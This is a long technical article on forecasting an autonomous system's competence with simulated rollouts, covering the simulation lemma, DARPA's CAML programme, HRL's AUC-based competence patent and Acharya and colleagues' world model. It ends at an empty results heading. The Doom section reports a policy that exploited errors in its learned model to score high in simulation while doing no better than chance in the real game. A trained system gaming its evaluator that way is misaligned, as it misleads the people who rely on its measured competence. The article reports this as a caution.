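# Assessing an autonomous system's competence with simulated future experience before deployment

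## Background: forecasting what an autonomous system will do

Competence assessment estimates how well an autonomous system, such as a robot, drone or self-driving car, will do a given task from a given starting point. Before deployment, engineers can use simulated future experience to make this estimate. They run the system's decision rule many times in a model of the situation ahead and count how often each outcome occurs. The method is most attractive where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, and where the system will face conditions for which there are no records of its behavior. The results depend heavily on how closely the model matches reality.

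Suppose a delivery robot is about to start work in an office building it has never entered. It has attempted 1,000 deliveries in three other buildings and completed 940, so 94% is its success rate for those buildings and the routes it happened to drive there. If it completed only 58 of the 100 deliveries that went past glass partitions, and 882 of the other 900, the average is a poor guide to how it will do in a building full of glass. An operator can find this out by sorting the record by condition, but only for conditions that the record contains. If no earlier building had a steep ramp, the operator can't learn from the record how the robot handles one.

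A forecast might estimate how often a robot that starts from a building's loading dock at nine in the morning will reach the fourth floor within ten minutes. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) define competence in roughly these terms, as a belief about a system's performance and expected outcomes under given starting conditions. Their example of a useful statement about an aircraft is "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes".

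### What goes into a simulated run

The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The simulation runs the policy unchanged because the policy is what is being tested. A strategy is a recognisable way of doing the task, and one policy may contain several. For example, in front of a crowded corridor, the same network may wait, edge past people, or turn back and take a longer route.

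An initial condition specifies the state of the robot and its surroundings at the start of the task, including which doors are open and where people are standing. A rollout is one simulated run of the policy from an initial condition to the end of the task. A prospective simulation is a set of rollouts of a situation that has not yet occurred, generated to judge the robot's competence in it.

Simulating future experience also requires a way to predict the consequences of the robot's actions. Engineers can write a physics simulator by hand or train a world model, which learns from data to predict what happens next, given what has happened and the action taken. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes video models whose predictions look plausible but don't change with the robot's actions in a way that supports decisions. For example, a convincing clip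 of the robot passing through a doorway is not evidence of competence if the model would have produced the same clip with the wheels turning backwards.

The policy and the world model then run in a closed loop. The policy receives an observation and picks an action, the model predicts the next observation, and the policy picks again. In Acharya and colleagues' set-up, only the first state comes from the real environment, and the model predicts the rest. In an open loop, engineers instead replay actions recorded elsewhere. Replay is a good way to check whether a model reproduces a known run, but judging competence requires a closed loop, because recorded actions do not respond to new events and so cannot show what the robot would do if a cleaner pushed a cart into its path.

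People who test such systems speak of "unseen scenarios", and the phrase covers situations that put very different demands on a model:

- The robot may face a new start. It has driven along corridors like these before, but never set out from this room. Data from nearby starts still constrain the predictions.
- It may face a new combination of familiar conditions. It has met glass partitions and it has met crowds, but never a crowd reflected in glass. The model has to join correctly two things that it learned separately.
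- It may face a condition outside the data, such as a ramp of eight degrees when no earlier building had one steeper than two. No data constrain the prediction here, and a neural network will produce one anyway.

### Counting successes

The basic estimate is the share of N rollouts that succeed. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws. The rollouts differ because the engineers draw the initial conditions from a range, because the model includes chance, or both. Without that variation, repeating a rollout would produce the same result.

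Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 83 of 100 rollouts. The standard error, which measures how much the observed success rate typically differs from the long-run rate, is √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the observed rate and N is the number of rollouts. Here it is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a long-run rate from roughly the mid-seventies to 90%. This sampling error comes from running a limited number of rollouts, and it shrinks with the square root of N. It would be about 0.4 points with ten thousand rollouts and about 0.04 with a million.

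The standard error formula is misleading when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 100 rollouts succeed, it gives a standard error of zero, but a policy that fails 3% of the time would still succeed in all 100 about one time in twenty.

We can also split the same rollouts by strategy. Suppose the robot took the main corridor in 60 of them and succeeded 45 times (75%), and took the service lift in the other 40 and succeeded 38 times (95%). The standard errors are about 5.6 and 3.4 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But the service lift may not be the better choice, because the policy picked its route in response to the conditions it encountered. Perhaps it took the corridor only on mornings when the lift was busy and everything was harder. To compare the strategies fairly, we would have to make the robot follow each one from the same initial conditions.

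### What more rollouts cannot fix

A million rollouts put the robot's success rate in simulation at 83.0%, give or take 0.04 points. If the real building's floors are more slippery than the simulated ones, and the real rate is 70%, that estimate is 13 points too high. This is model error, which comes from differences between the simulation and reality, and more rollouts do not reduce it. Only evidence from outside the simulation can reveal it, such as a few paired trials, in which a real run and a simulated one start from matched conditions.

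*PrimeSim* (2026), which introduces a world model for robot arms, reports a test that helps distinguish sampling error from error in the world model. The test ran eight policies of different quality from the same 300 starts each in LIBERO, a conventional simulator that stood in for reality, and in two world models. One was a publicly released video generator that developers had adapted to the LIBERO tasks. It underestimated the success rates of the three best policies, which succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of LIBERO runs, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. Sampling error on 300 runs at those rates is only a little over 2 points. The PrimeSim model, tested with the same policies and number of runs, was off by 2.8 points on average and by no more than 7.0, so the gap in accuracy comes from the models rather than the amount of sampling. Because LIBERO is itself a simulator, the test doesn't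 establish how closely either model matches a real robot arm.

How good a model looks is a weak guide to its model error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines model error by how much the model's departures from the real environment spoil the plans made with it, rather than by how well the model fits the data statistically. For assessment, the effect that matters is the one on outcomes. A world model could reproduce every ceiling tile in the office correctly and still be useless for assessment if it let the robot's shoulder pass through door frames.

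### Why errors build up over a rollout

In a closed loop, each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, so small errors can grow. Suppose the simulated floor grips slightly better than the real one. After three seconds, the simulated robot is five centimetres ahead of where the real one would be, so the policy receives a slightly different view and chooses a slightly different action. The simulated robot then gets through a doorway where the real one would clip the frame. Predictions involving contact are especially sensitive to such errors. *PlayWorld* (2026), a study of world models for robot manipulation, points out that small errors in the timing, position or force of a contact can lead to qualitatively different outcomes.

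The error at each step may also grow as the simulated run drifts, because the model has to predict from inputs less and less like the real recordings it learned from. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. When agents returned to a room in a generated world, the world model had to predict the room from stored history. All four models tested made good use of the history when it contained real frames, but two of the designs lost almost all of that ability once it included their own earlier predictions. Such a model might generate a different lobby when a simulated delivery robot leaves and comes back.

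Feedback can also prevent drift, because a policy that steers back towards the middle of the corridor will cancel many small errors before they matter. A classic result, the simulation lemma, bounds how bad the drift can get. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* as a step towards an algorithm that learns by exploring.

A plain form of it goes as follows. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that at each step the model's distribution over next states is within e of the real one, measured in this way. Then the probability of success over a task of T steps can be wrong by at most

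1 − (1 − e)^T.

This follows from comparing a real run and a simulated run that start in the same state, with their chance events matched as closely as possible. While the two runs are in the same state, each step takes them to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. They therefore match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Runs that match throughout have the same outcome, so the outcomes differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)^T.

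Over 100 steps, the error can reach about 9.5 percentage points if e is 0.001 and about 63 if e is 0.01. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute, by which time the error can reach 45 points even with the smaller e. A model that is 99% right at every step can therefore give almost no guarantee about a fairly short task.

In their version of the lemma, Kearns and Singh limited the error in every transition probability and payoff, and showed that a policy's total return in simulation is then within a chosen tolerance of its real return. The form above follows from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which tracks how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after each step. Older proofs in effect added up the errors, which gives a bound of T × e. When e is 0.01, that bound reaches 100 percentage points after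 100 steps and keeps growing, although no probability can be wrong by more than 100 points.

Some sources, such as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describe the error as growing with the square of the task's length, T. That applies when rewards are summed over every step, because an early divergence affects all the rewards after it. When the task is judged only as a success or failure, the error bound grows roughly in proportion to T while e is small.

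Lobel and Parr used an example with two states to show that no cleverer proof could give a better guarantee. In reality, the system stays in the good state forever. In the model, it has a probability e at each step of slipping into a bad state that it never leaves. If the system starts in the good state, its real success rate is 100%, but its simulated success rate after 100 steps with e = 0.001 is 90.5%, which is exactly as far off as the bound allows. The reverse case is more worrying, because the simulation omits a small real chance of getting stuck and shows a perfect record. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that improvement has to come from how developers train the model.

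### Where the model has to be right

The lemma requires the limit e to hold only in the states that this policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version in which the bound uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model. If the robot never goes near the roof terrace, the model's errors about the terrace do not affect the bound, however large they are.

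The weak point for an unseen scenario is that developers estimate a model's error on data recorded where earlier systems went. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second simulation lemma, in which the error in evaluating a policy has one term for the model's error on the data and another for how far that policy differs from the one that collected the data. So a model trained on a cautious robot's data may predict cautious driving accurately but be wrong about a robot that drives less cautiously, even in the same building. In a new building the surroundings also change, so a small e measured on the old recordings may not hold there.

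Kearns and Singh dealt with this by using a pessimistic model. Their algorithm treats a state as known only after the system has tried every action there many times. The model keeps the known states and replaces all others with a dead-end state that gives no reward. A policy therefore never looks better in the model than it is in reality, apart from a small estimation error. A neural world model has no such dead end. If a door resembles nothing in its training data, the model still generates a corridor behind it, and the rollout continues as it would for a familiar door.

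Kearns and Singh assumed a finite list of states that the system can observe directly, but a robot that works from camera images has no such list. For these robots, e is better treated as a way of reasoning about error than as a number to look up.

### A policy that exploited its model

In *World Models* (2018), an early and much-cited example, Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. Finally, they trained a policy with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned game and moved it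 to the real one.

In early experiments, the policy learned to survive without dodging. It moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made any fireball that began to form vanish. Neither is possible in the real game. Training rewarded only survival, so it pushed the policy towards states where the model was wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the model put into its predictions, with a setting called temperature. They trained a policy at each of several temperatures and compared its score in the learned game with its average over 100 real games:

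| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the policy with the best simulated score did no better than chance. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the tricks unreliable, and at 1.15 the policy solved the real task comfortably. Only tests in the real game could show that 1.15 was a good setting, and the simulated score there was too low rather than too high.

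World models have improved a great deal since then. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how later designs take account of history and represent uncertainty explicitly. Even so, developers should not rely on a model alone to assess a policy that trained inside it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy in their model, whereas assessment usually tests a policy that learned elsewhere. Such a policy has had no opportunity to adapt to the model's mistakes, so even a flawed model may give a reasonably accurate assessment of it. Much of this protection is lost if developers generate hundreds of candidates and keep the one with the highest simulated score, because this tends to select policies whose performance the model overestimates.

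*DreamTest* (2026), a method for finding failures of trained agents, adapts a kind of world model built for training so that testers can start an episode from a configuration they choose and learn whether the agent would fail from there.

Simulated evaluations are often used to decide which of two policies is better, but theory offers only limited guarantees that they will choose correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. It proves that on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every pair correctly or rates all policies equally. There is no general guarantee for small sets either. A guarantee is still possible when tasks are short or the difference between policies is large. By the simulation lemma, if each of two simulated success rates can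 be wrong by up to 9.5 percentage points, a simulated lead of more than 19 points must be real. A smaller lead may also be real, but the lemma does not guarantee it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even with a perfect model, the operator could not know whether tomorrow's nine o'clock delivery will succeed, because somebody may step out of the lift at the wrong moment. This is aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from chance or hidden factors in the world, and more training data does not remove it. A good model reproduces it, so people step out at the wrong moment in about the same proportion of rollouts as of real deliveries.

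By contrast, uncertainty about whether the robot's wheels grip the polished stone in the new lobby is epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in the model's data and can be reduced by collecting more. The grip is the same every morning, so ten minutes of driving there would settle the question.

A forecast of 83% success can reflect either kind of uncertainty, and the difference matters when deciding whether to deploy. If people at the lift cause all the failures, the operator can expect about 17 failed deliveries in the first hundred and plan for them. If the only doubt is whether the wheels will grip the floor, there is an 83% chance that all hundred deliveries succeed and a 17% chance that they all fail. An hour of testing in the lobby is very useful in the second case but adds little in the first.

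Rollouts from a single learned model capture randomness in the environment much better than uncertainty about the model itself. Every rollout uses the same model, so an error in it affects them all, and their results can agree closely while being far from the truth. The policy that Ha and Schmidhuber trained at the lowest temperature averaged 2,086 steps in the learned game, with a standard deviation of only 140. A common remedy is to train several models on the same data and look for where their predictions differ, which suggests that the data were insufficient to determine the outcome. But models with the same gap in their data can make similar wrong predictions, so forecasters also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, against real outcomes.

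## 2019–2022: simulating the future from stored experience

In January 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) research programme. It aimed to develop learning systems that could report to the people working with them how well they were likely to perform under given conditions, and how much experience they had of those conditions. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can distinguish a person from an object with 90% accuracy in such weather and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other has 99% accuracy but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

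Sampling error alone would not be a reason to avoid the 99% car. If it had made 99 identifications on rainy nights and got one wrong, a 95% confidence interval for its long-run accuracy would run from about 94.5% to almost 100%, which is still above 90%. The number of runs matters more as a rough indication of how varied the car's experience is. If all 99 were on well-lit streets, the passenger could infer little from them about the car's accuracy on an unlit country road.

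Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that DARPA planned three years of research and a one-year demonstration for its CAML programme. Research teams were to build a memory of the conditions a system had met, identify the strategies in its behaviour and what controlled them, and turn the results into statements people could understand. DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, says the agency also wanted systems to identify the situations in which each strategy applies. The page now lists the programme as complete.

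### Finding strategies in an agent's paths

A trained network contains no list of its strategies, so people have to infer them from its behaviour. The research company Charles River Analytics tried this in a CAML project called ALPACA, with the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin. The company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes how the team trained an agent to find its way around MiniGrid, a simple simulated world made of square cells. The agent learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery floors and to take the shortest path on normal ones. To recover these strategies from the agent's behaviour alone, the team plotted its paths over many trials, and the paths fell into clusters that matched the strategies.

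Suppose we describe each path by its length and by how close it came to an obstacle. Long paths with plenty of clearance would gather in one part of the plot and short paths with little clearance in another. We would not need to look inside the network, so the method could also work on a system somebody else had built. But two strategies this distinct are easy to separate, and Charles River Analytics gave no error rate for the grouping. If an agent left gradually more clearance as the floor got wetter, the points would spread continuously across the plot, and the number of strategies would depend on how the analyst divided them.

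As with the delivery robot's corridor and lift, comparing the groups' success rates would be an unfair test of the strategies, because the agent chose its route to suit the floor. Separating the route's effect from the floor's requires causal assumptions. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes learning probabilistic causal models, which represent how conditions such as weather and terrain affect performance, and using them to inform the operator. The team planned to move from MiniGrid to AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, and then to an outdoor robot called the Campus Jackal.

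The defence company BAE Systems focused on the conditions that control competence. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), its engineers describe a network that estimated the distance to obstacles so that a vehicle could manoeuvre when one came within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 simulated images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. They then used a statistical method to search for recurring combinations of conditions, and it found more useful ones when they also gave it data on the network's strategy and performance. However, they measured competence on the training images, where a network usually does better than on new ones.

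Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise grouped records of an agent's behaviour to find patterns and the conditions behind them. All this work starts from recorded behaviour, so an operator who wants to know how the system would behave in a situation it has not met needs some way to extend the record.

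### Turning a record into a simulator

HRL Laboratories, a research company, filed a provisional patent application in September 2019 for a method of assessing an autonomous system by simulating its future experience. It received US patent 11,420,655 in August 2022. The patent, *System and method for safety and efficacy override of an autonomous system* (Pilly, Ketz and Howard, 2022), treats the system under test as a black box that turns situations into actions. The system can be a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a human driver.

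A car's cameras, radar and other sensors produce far more data than a simulation can easily predict, so the design first compresses the data into a small set of numbers. It does this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it.

A second network, the action generator, learns from the car's log to imitate the car's steering, throttle and brake settings, and it replaces the real policy in the simulation. An imitation is necessary when the driver is human, because nobody can run a person thousands of times in a simulation. If the policy is a trained network, it would be safer to run that network itself, because an imitation adds its own errors. For example, if the car has never had to brake hard, its log contains no hard stops to imitate, and the action generator may respond quite differently from the real policy when a simulated lorry pulls out.

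The design then extracts concepts by clustering activity patterns in the action generator. Inputs that produce similar activity share a concept, so experience of one muddy track can inform predictions about another. In earlier work that Pilly and colleagues cite, adding such concepts to a deep network reduced its classification errors by 42.5%, although classification is a different task from forecasting. When the car encounters something new enough to change the clusters, the networks that depend on them retrain offline.

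These concepts need not correspond to anything a person would name. But Pilly and colleagues also want an operator to be able to specify a hypothetical situation, such as following a leader on dirt in rain, so somebody has to know which clusters represent dirt and which represent rain. The design can store labelled concepts such as "construction zone" alongside the unnamed ones, which solves the problem where labels exist. A harder problem is that the clusters come from a network that imitates the car's actions. If the car drives the same way on a wet road and on black ice, the clusters may not separate the two, even though the outcomes are very different.

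The last component, the episodic world model, takes the current concepts and an action and predicts the next concepts, the next reward and whether the episode ends. The reward is a number that rates performance at that moment, for example by how close the car is to the middle of its lane. The simulation draws each next state at random from the model's predicted probabilities. The model and the action generator run in a closed loop until the model predicts the end of the episode or the rollout reaches a set length.

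An operator can start these rollouts from the car's present situation or from a hypothetical one. Pilly and colleagues say the model gives "constrained estimates of performance in related but unseen new scenarios". Following a leader on dirt in rain fits that description if the car has followed a leader, driven on dirt and driven in rain, but never all at once. It doesn't fit if the car has never driven on dirt.

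### Keeping old experience usable

A simulator built from a car's record must retain what it learned from the whole record, which neural networks do poorly. A network trained on new data tends to overwrite what it learned from old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If a car drove on snow last winter and on dry roads this summer, its world model might no longer predict snow.

*Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly, 2019) describes HRL's solution. Before the model learns a new task, it generates rollouts of the old ones. Training then mixes these with the new data, so the model rehearses old tasks without the original recordings. In tests on Atari games, a model trained this way kept its ability to predict earlier games as it learned new ones. Results were more mixed for the agent that used the model to play.

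The patent combines this rehearsal with a buffer of raw recordings that discards the oldest first. Once last winter's recordings are gone, the car's only data about snow is what the model generates. If the model slightly overestimates how well snow grips, each round of rehearsal repeats the error, and no recording remains to correct it.

HRL also worked on this kind of model in STELLAR, a project on machines that keep learning after deployment, carried out under an Air Force contract from 2018 to 2022. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) lists a "self-preserving world model" among the project's nine components.

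### From a rollout to a single number

Each rollout produces a reward at every step, and the HRL design combines these into one cumulative value. When the aim is to keep the driver safe, Pilly and colleagues suggest using the minimum reward as that value. Suppose a car earns 0.9 at each of nine steps and 0.1 at the tenth, when it almost hits a cyclist. The average is still high, at 0.82, despite the near miss, but the minimum is 0.1.

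When the aim is to reach a destination, they suggest using the maximum reward, because the car only has to arrive once. If the reward is 0 throughout the journey and 1 on arrival, even a perfect trip has a minimum of 0. The maximum can mislead on tasks where safety also matters, since a car that hit the cyclist and then reached its destination would still get the highest score.

Pilly and colleagues compare two sets of rollouts, which they call targets and lures, rather than counting the rollouts that reach a required value. In the body of the patent, a target rollout uses the actions that the action generator selects, and a lure rollout uses random actions other than the selected ones. The claims, which define what a patent legally protects, describe a different comparison, between performance estimates from simulations run once for the task objective and once for a "lure objective".

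How lures are defined can change the score a great deal. Suppose a car has to stay in its lane on a straight motorway. Random steering soon takes it out of the lane, so lures built from other actions do much worse than the targets. But if the lure objective is to keep a safe distance from the car in front, the same steady driving may earn high rewards for both objectives, making the target and lure results similar.

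The competence score measures how well the two sets separate. We pick a reward threshold and work out what share of the targets and what share of the lures lie above it. Plotting the target share against the lure share for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool for judging how well a test tells two groups apart. The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. If T is the reward of a randomly chosen target rollout and L that of a randomly chosen lure, then

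AUC = P(T > L) + ½ P(T = L).

The AUC is the probability that a target scores higher than a lure, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every target scores higher than every lure and 0.5 if neither group tends to score higher.

### Why AUC is not a success rate

Pilly and colleagues write that the AUC reveals how likely the system is to achieve a good outcome in the simulated future. A small example shows that it doesn't. Suppose a run needs a reward of at least 10 to count as a success:

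| Target rewards | Lure rewards | Target runs that succeed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 12, 13 | 12, 13 | 100% | 0.5 |

With targets of 3 and 4, every target scores higher than every lure, so the AUC is perfect even though no run comes close to succeeding. This could happen to a car on an icy bridge that skids whatever it does, but skids less violently with the policy's gentle braking than with random steering. With targets and lures both at 12 and 13, the four pairings give one win, one loss and two ties, so the AUC is 0.5 even though every run succeeds. This could happen in an empty car park, where almost any steering is safe.

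The AUC measures how much better the policy's choices are than the alternatives, which helps show whether the policy has learned anything. It doesn't measure whether the car is likely to crash, which matters more to a passenger. An unnecessary alert in a car park is a nuisance, but a perfect score on an icy bridge could leave the car in control when it is about to crash.

The argument for the AUC is that plain success probability suffers from response bias, a term from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments pick out signals from noise. A radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker will never miss one, even if he can't tell aircraft from noise. Counting his false alarms as well separates his ability to detect aircraft from his readiness to report them, and an ROC curve does this for every level of readiness. Similarly, a competence forecast might be high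 only because the forecaster is optimistic about everything, and comparing it with lures would remove that bias.

This works when the world model's error is the same for targets and lures. Suppose the true rewards are 8 and 9 for the targets and 6 and 7 for the lures, and the world model adds 3 to all of them. The simulated success rate is then 100% when the true rate is 0%, but the AUC is still correctly 1. The AUC therefore has an advantage over the success rate for comparing policies or checking that a policy has learned its task.

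But the AUC is immune to this error because it ignores how high the rewards are, and the decision to deploy depends on how high they are. It also doesn't protect against model errors that affect targets and lures differently. Such errors seem likely in practice, since the car's log contains mostly actions the car chose and few of the random ones that lures use. Counting the rollouts that reach a fixed standard also doesn't depend on someone deciding when to say yes, as a radar operator does. If the count is too optimistic, the cause is model error, which developers can detect by comparing forecasts with real outcomes.

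Pilly and colleagues mention using the simulations to check whether the system will continue to meet its objective and how far it might fall short. That check would fill much of the gap, but they don't include it in the rule for handing over control. The patent's broadest claim requires only some "measure of competence", and the AUC appears only in narrower claims, so the design doesn't depend on the AUC. Acharya and colleagues used the probabilities of outcomes directly, and Pilly later took a similar approach. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) score imagined rollouts by the predicted probability of success.

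### Counting experience and handing over control

A score from simulations means little if the model has hardly any data about the situation. The HRL design therefore adds a depth-of-experience estimate, which measures how often the system has used a strategy for a given task under given conditions. The design estimates how densely past experience fills the region of compressed states around the present one, rather than counting exact matches, because no two moments on the road produce exactly the same sensor data. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface to scattered data and estimates the uncertainty at each point. Another network learns to reproduce these estimates while the system is running.

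One way to combine the two measures is to multiply them:

combined score = AUC × min(1, experience / desired experience).

If the AUC is 0.9 and the system has 50 units of experience but developers want 200, the combined score is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. Experience beyond 200 units does not raise the score.

The desired level strongly affects the result. Suppose DARPA's two cars are scored with their accuracies in place of the AUC, and the 90% car has 1,000 runs while the 99% car has 90. If developers want 50 runs, the scores are 0.90 and 0.99, and the more accurate car wins. If they want 1,000, the 99% car's score drops to about 0.09. The ranking reverses when the desired number exceeds 99, and Pilly and colleagues give no method for choosing that number.

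Multiplication also obscures the reason for a low score. A policy scores 0.5 if it has plenty of experience but does no better than the lures, or if it beats every lure but has half the desired experience. More driving may fix a lack of experience, whereas a policy that can't beat the lures probably needs retraining. The patent's alternative avoids this problem by setting separate minimums for the AUC and for experience. If either falls below its minimum, the system warns the user or hands over control of the brakes, steering and accelerator. An assistive system can also use this method to take over from a human driver whose predicted competence is too low.

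The experience estimate is a sensible check on the simulations, but it depends on the compressed states. If black ice and wet tarmac produce the same sensor readings, they get the same code, and years of driving on wet roads will count as experience of ice. Later researchers developed other ways to detect unfamiliar conditions, including forecasts with uncertainty estimates.

Handing over control also requires a simulation that extends far enough ahead. Pilly and colleagues suggest that the driver of an autonomous car may need 10 seconds or more to take over, and they give 30 steps a second as an example operating speed for a car. A useful warning would therefore need a forecast of at least 300 steps. By the simulation lemma, if a model has an error of 0.001 per step, its estimate of the chance of an event over that period could be off by up to 26 percentage points. The inventors accept that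 an assessment holds only while the model's predictions remain accurate, but they don't measure how long that is for a car.

### The Atari pilot

The patent includes one test of the competence score. HRL trained one agent on 20 million frames of an Atari game and another on fewer than one million, to get a good player and a bad one. For each of 20 real episodes, the researchers ran 20 simulations of 50 steps and compared the target and lure rewards. The AUC was significantly higher for the well-trained agent, although the two agents' scores partly overlapped. Pilly and colleagues present this test alongside the rehearsal experiments of Ketz and colleagues, whose paper does not include the AUC comparison.

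The result shows that the rollouts carried some information about skill, since the better agent's choices led to higher simulated rewards. But that agent had at least 20 times as much training, so the gap to detect was large. Pilly and colleagues also don't report whether the average simulated reward, without any lures, would have distinguished the agents as well as the AUC did. That comparison would have been the most direct test of their argument for the AUC.

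Scores for single episodes would have been noisy. With 20 targets and 20 lures drawn from the same distribution, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.09, so a score of 0.6 from one episode would be weak evidence that the agent's choices made any difference. Averaging over 20 episodes makes comparisons between agents more reliable, but a car deciding whether to hand over control must judge a single situation, so it would need many more rollouts for each decision.

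The pilot used a known game, so it did not test the design's promised forecasts for unseen scenarios. It also did not involve a physical system or test the depth-of-experience estimate. Its rollouts were short for driving, since 50 steps at 30 a second cover less than two seconds. A test closer to the intended use would have kept one combination of conditions, such as dirt with rain, out of the training data and then compared the forecasts with what happened when the vehicle drove in those conditions.

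## 2022: outcome probabilities from a learned model of the world

A passenger about to cross an icy bridge wants to know the probability of a crash, which an AUC score doesn't provide. Acharya and colleagues estimated such probabilities by counting how often each outcome occurred in rollouts of a learned world model. They compared these forecasts with the actual outcomes from 1,000 starting points in each of two test environments.

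### Learning from random actions

Acharya and colleagues trained their model on runs in which the agent acted at random, whereas HRL's design learned from the car's own log. Training on random actions does not tie the model to one task or policy, so engineers can use it to forecast a new policy's results without retraining it. The random runs also include the results of bad choices, which the model needs as training data to predict a bad policy's failures.

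Acharya and colleagues say random actions ensure thorough exploration. That is plausible in a small environment, but a robot arm moving at random will rarely pick up a cup, and even more rarely pour from it. In an airliner, collecting data by moving the controls at random would be too dangerous.

The model also has to represent chance properly. Suppose a ball rolls towards the tip of a robot arm and may pass it on either side. A network trained to minimize average error will predict an impossible path down the middle, through the arm. To count outcomes, the model should send the ball left in some rollouts and right in others, in realistic proportions.

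Acharya and colleagues modeled the world with a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means that the network carries a summary of earlier states and actions from each step to the next. The network also uses a latent variable, z, a set of random numbers that stands for whatever the recorded states don't reveal. Different values of z lead to different next states, so one might send a ball left and another might send it right. Acharya and colleagues didn't use generative adversarial networks, another common kind of generative model, because these often leave out some of the possible outcomes.

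During training, an encoder reads the run so far and proposes a probability distribution q for z. A decoder takes the same history and a value of z drawn from q, and predicts the next state. Training minimises

loss = sum over all steps of [ −log p(next state | history, z) + β × KL(q ‖ p(z)) ].

The first term is large when the decoder gave a low probability to the state that came next. In the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the distribution q is from p(z), a standard distribution that the researchers chose in advance.

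The second term matters because the model forecasts without the encoder. It draws z from p(z) instead, so the decoder will make sensible predictions only if it trained on similar values. But if the penalty is too strong, q can become identical to p(z). z then carries no information, and the decoder learns to ignore it. Acharya and colleagues therefore started the weight β at 0 and raised it during training to a value above 1.

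### From one real state to a forecast

The agent in these experiments chose its actions with a planner, which considers possible action sequences before each move. A rollout starts from the one real state and repeats the following steps until the time limit:

1. The planner proposes a number of action sequences covering the next few steps.
2. A separate planning model predicts where each sequence would lead.
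3. A reward function scores the predictions, and the planner keeps only the first action of the best sequence.
4. The world model takes that action and draws the next state at random from its predicted distribution.

The whole procedure runs N times, and a user can then sort the rollouts by any outcome of interest.

The planning model is a deterministic recurrent network, so it always makes the same prediction from the same input. Acharya and colleagues used it because planning with random predictions was harder, and they left that problem aside. The model is part of the policy under test, so an engineer who replaced it would be assessing a different agent.

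Keeping the two models separate also helps with assessment, because a planner can exploit an error in its planning model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's policy did in the learned Doom game. A forecast made with the same model would repeat the error and predict success. A separate world model may reveal the error, but if both models learned from the same data, they may share it.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over many forecasts, where f is the forecast probability of success and o is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better. The score averages over many forecasts because one run can't show whether a forecast of 80% was right, since the run either succeeds or fails.

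A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster who knows nothing about the run can score 0.25 by always forecasting 50%, so a score above 0.25 is worse than that uninformed baseline.

If the true probability of success is p, the expected score for a forecast f is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's error and the second comes from chance. When p is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of 100% scores 0.20, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating never improves the average score, so statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. Scores from different environments aren't directly comparable, because even a perfect forecaster scores worse where chance plays a larger role.

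### Results on CartPole and Pusher

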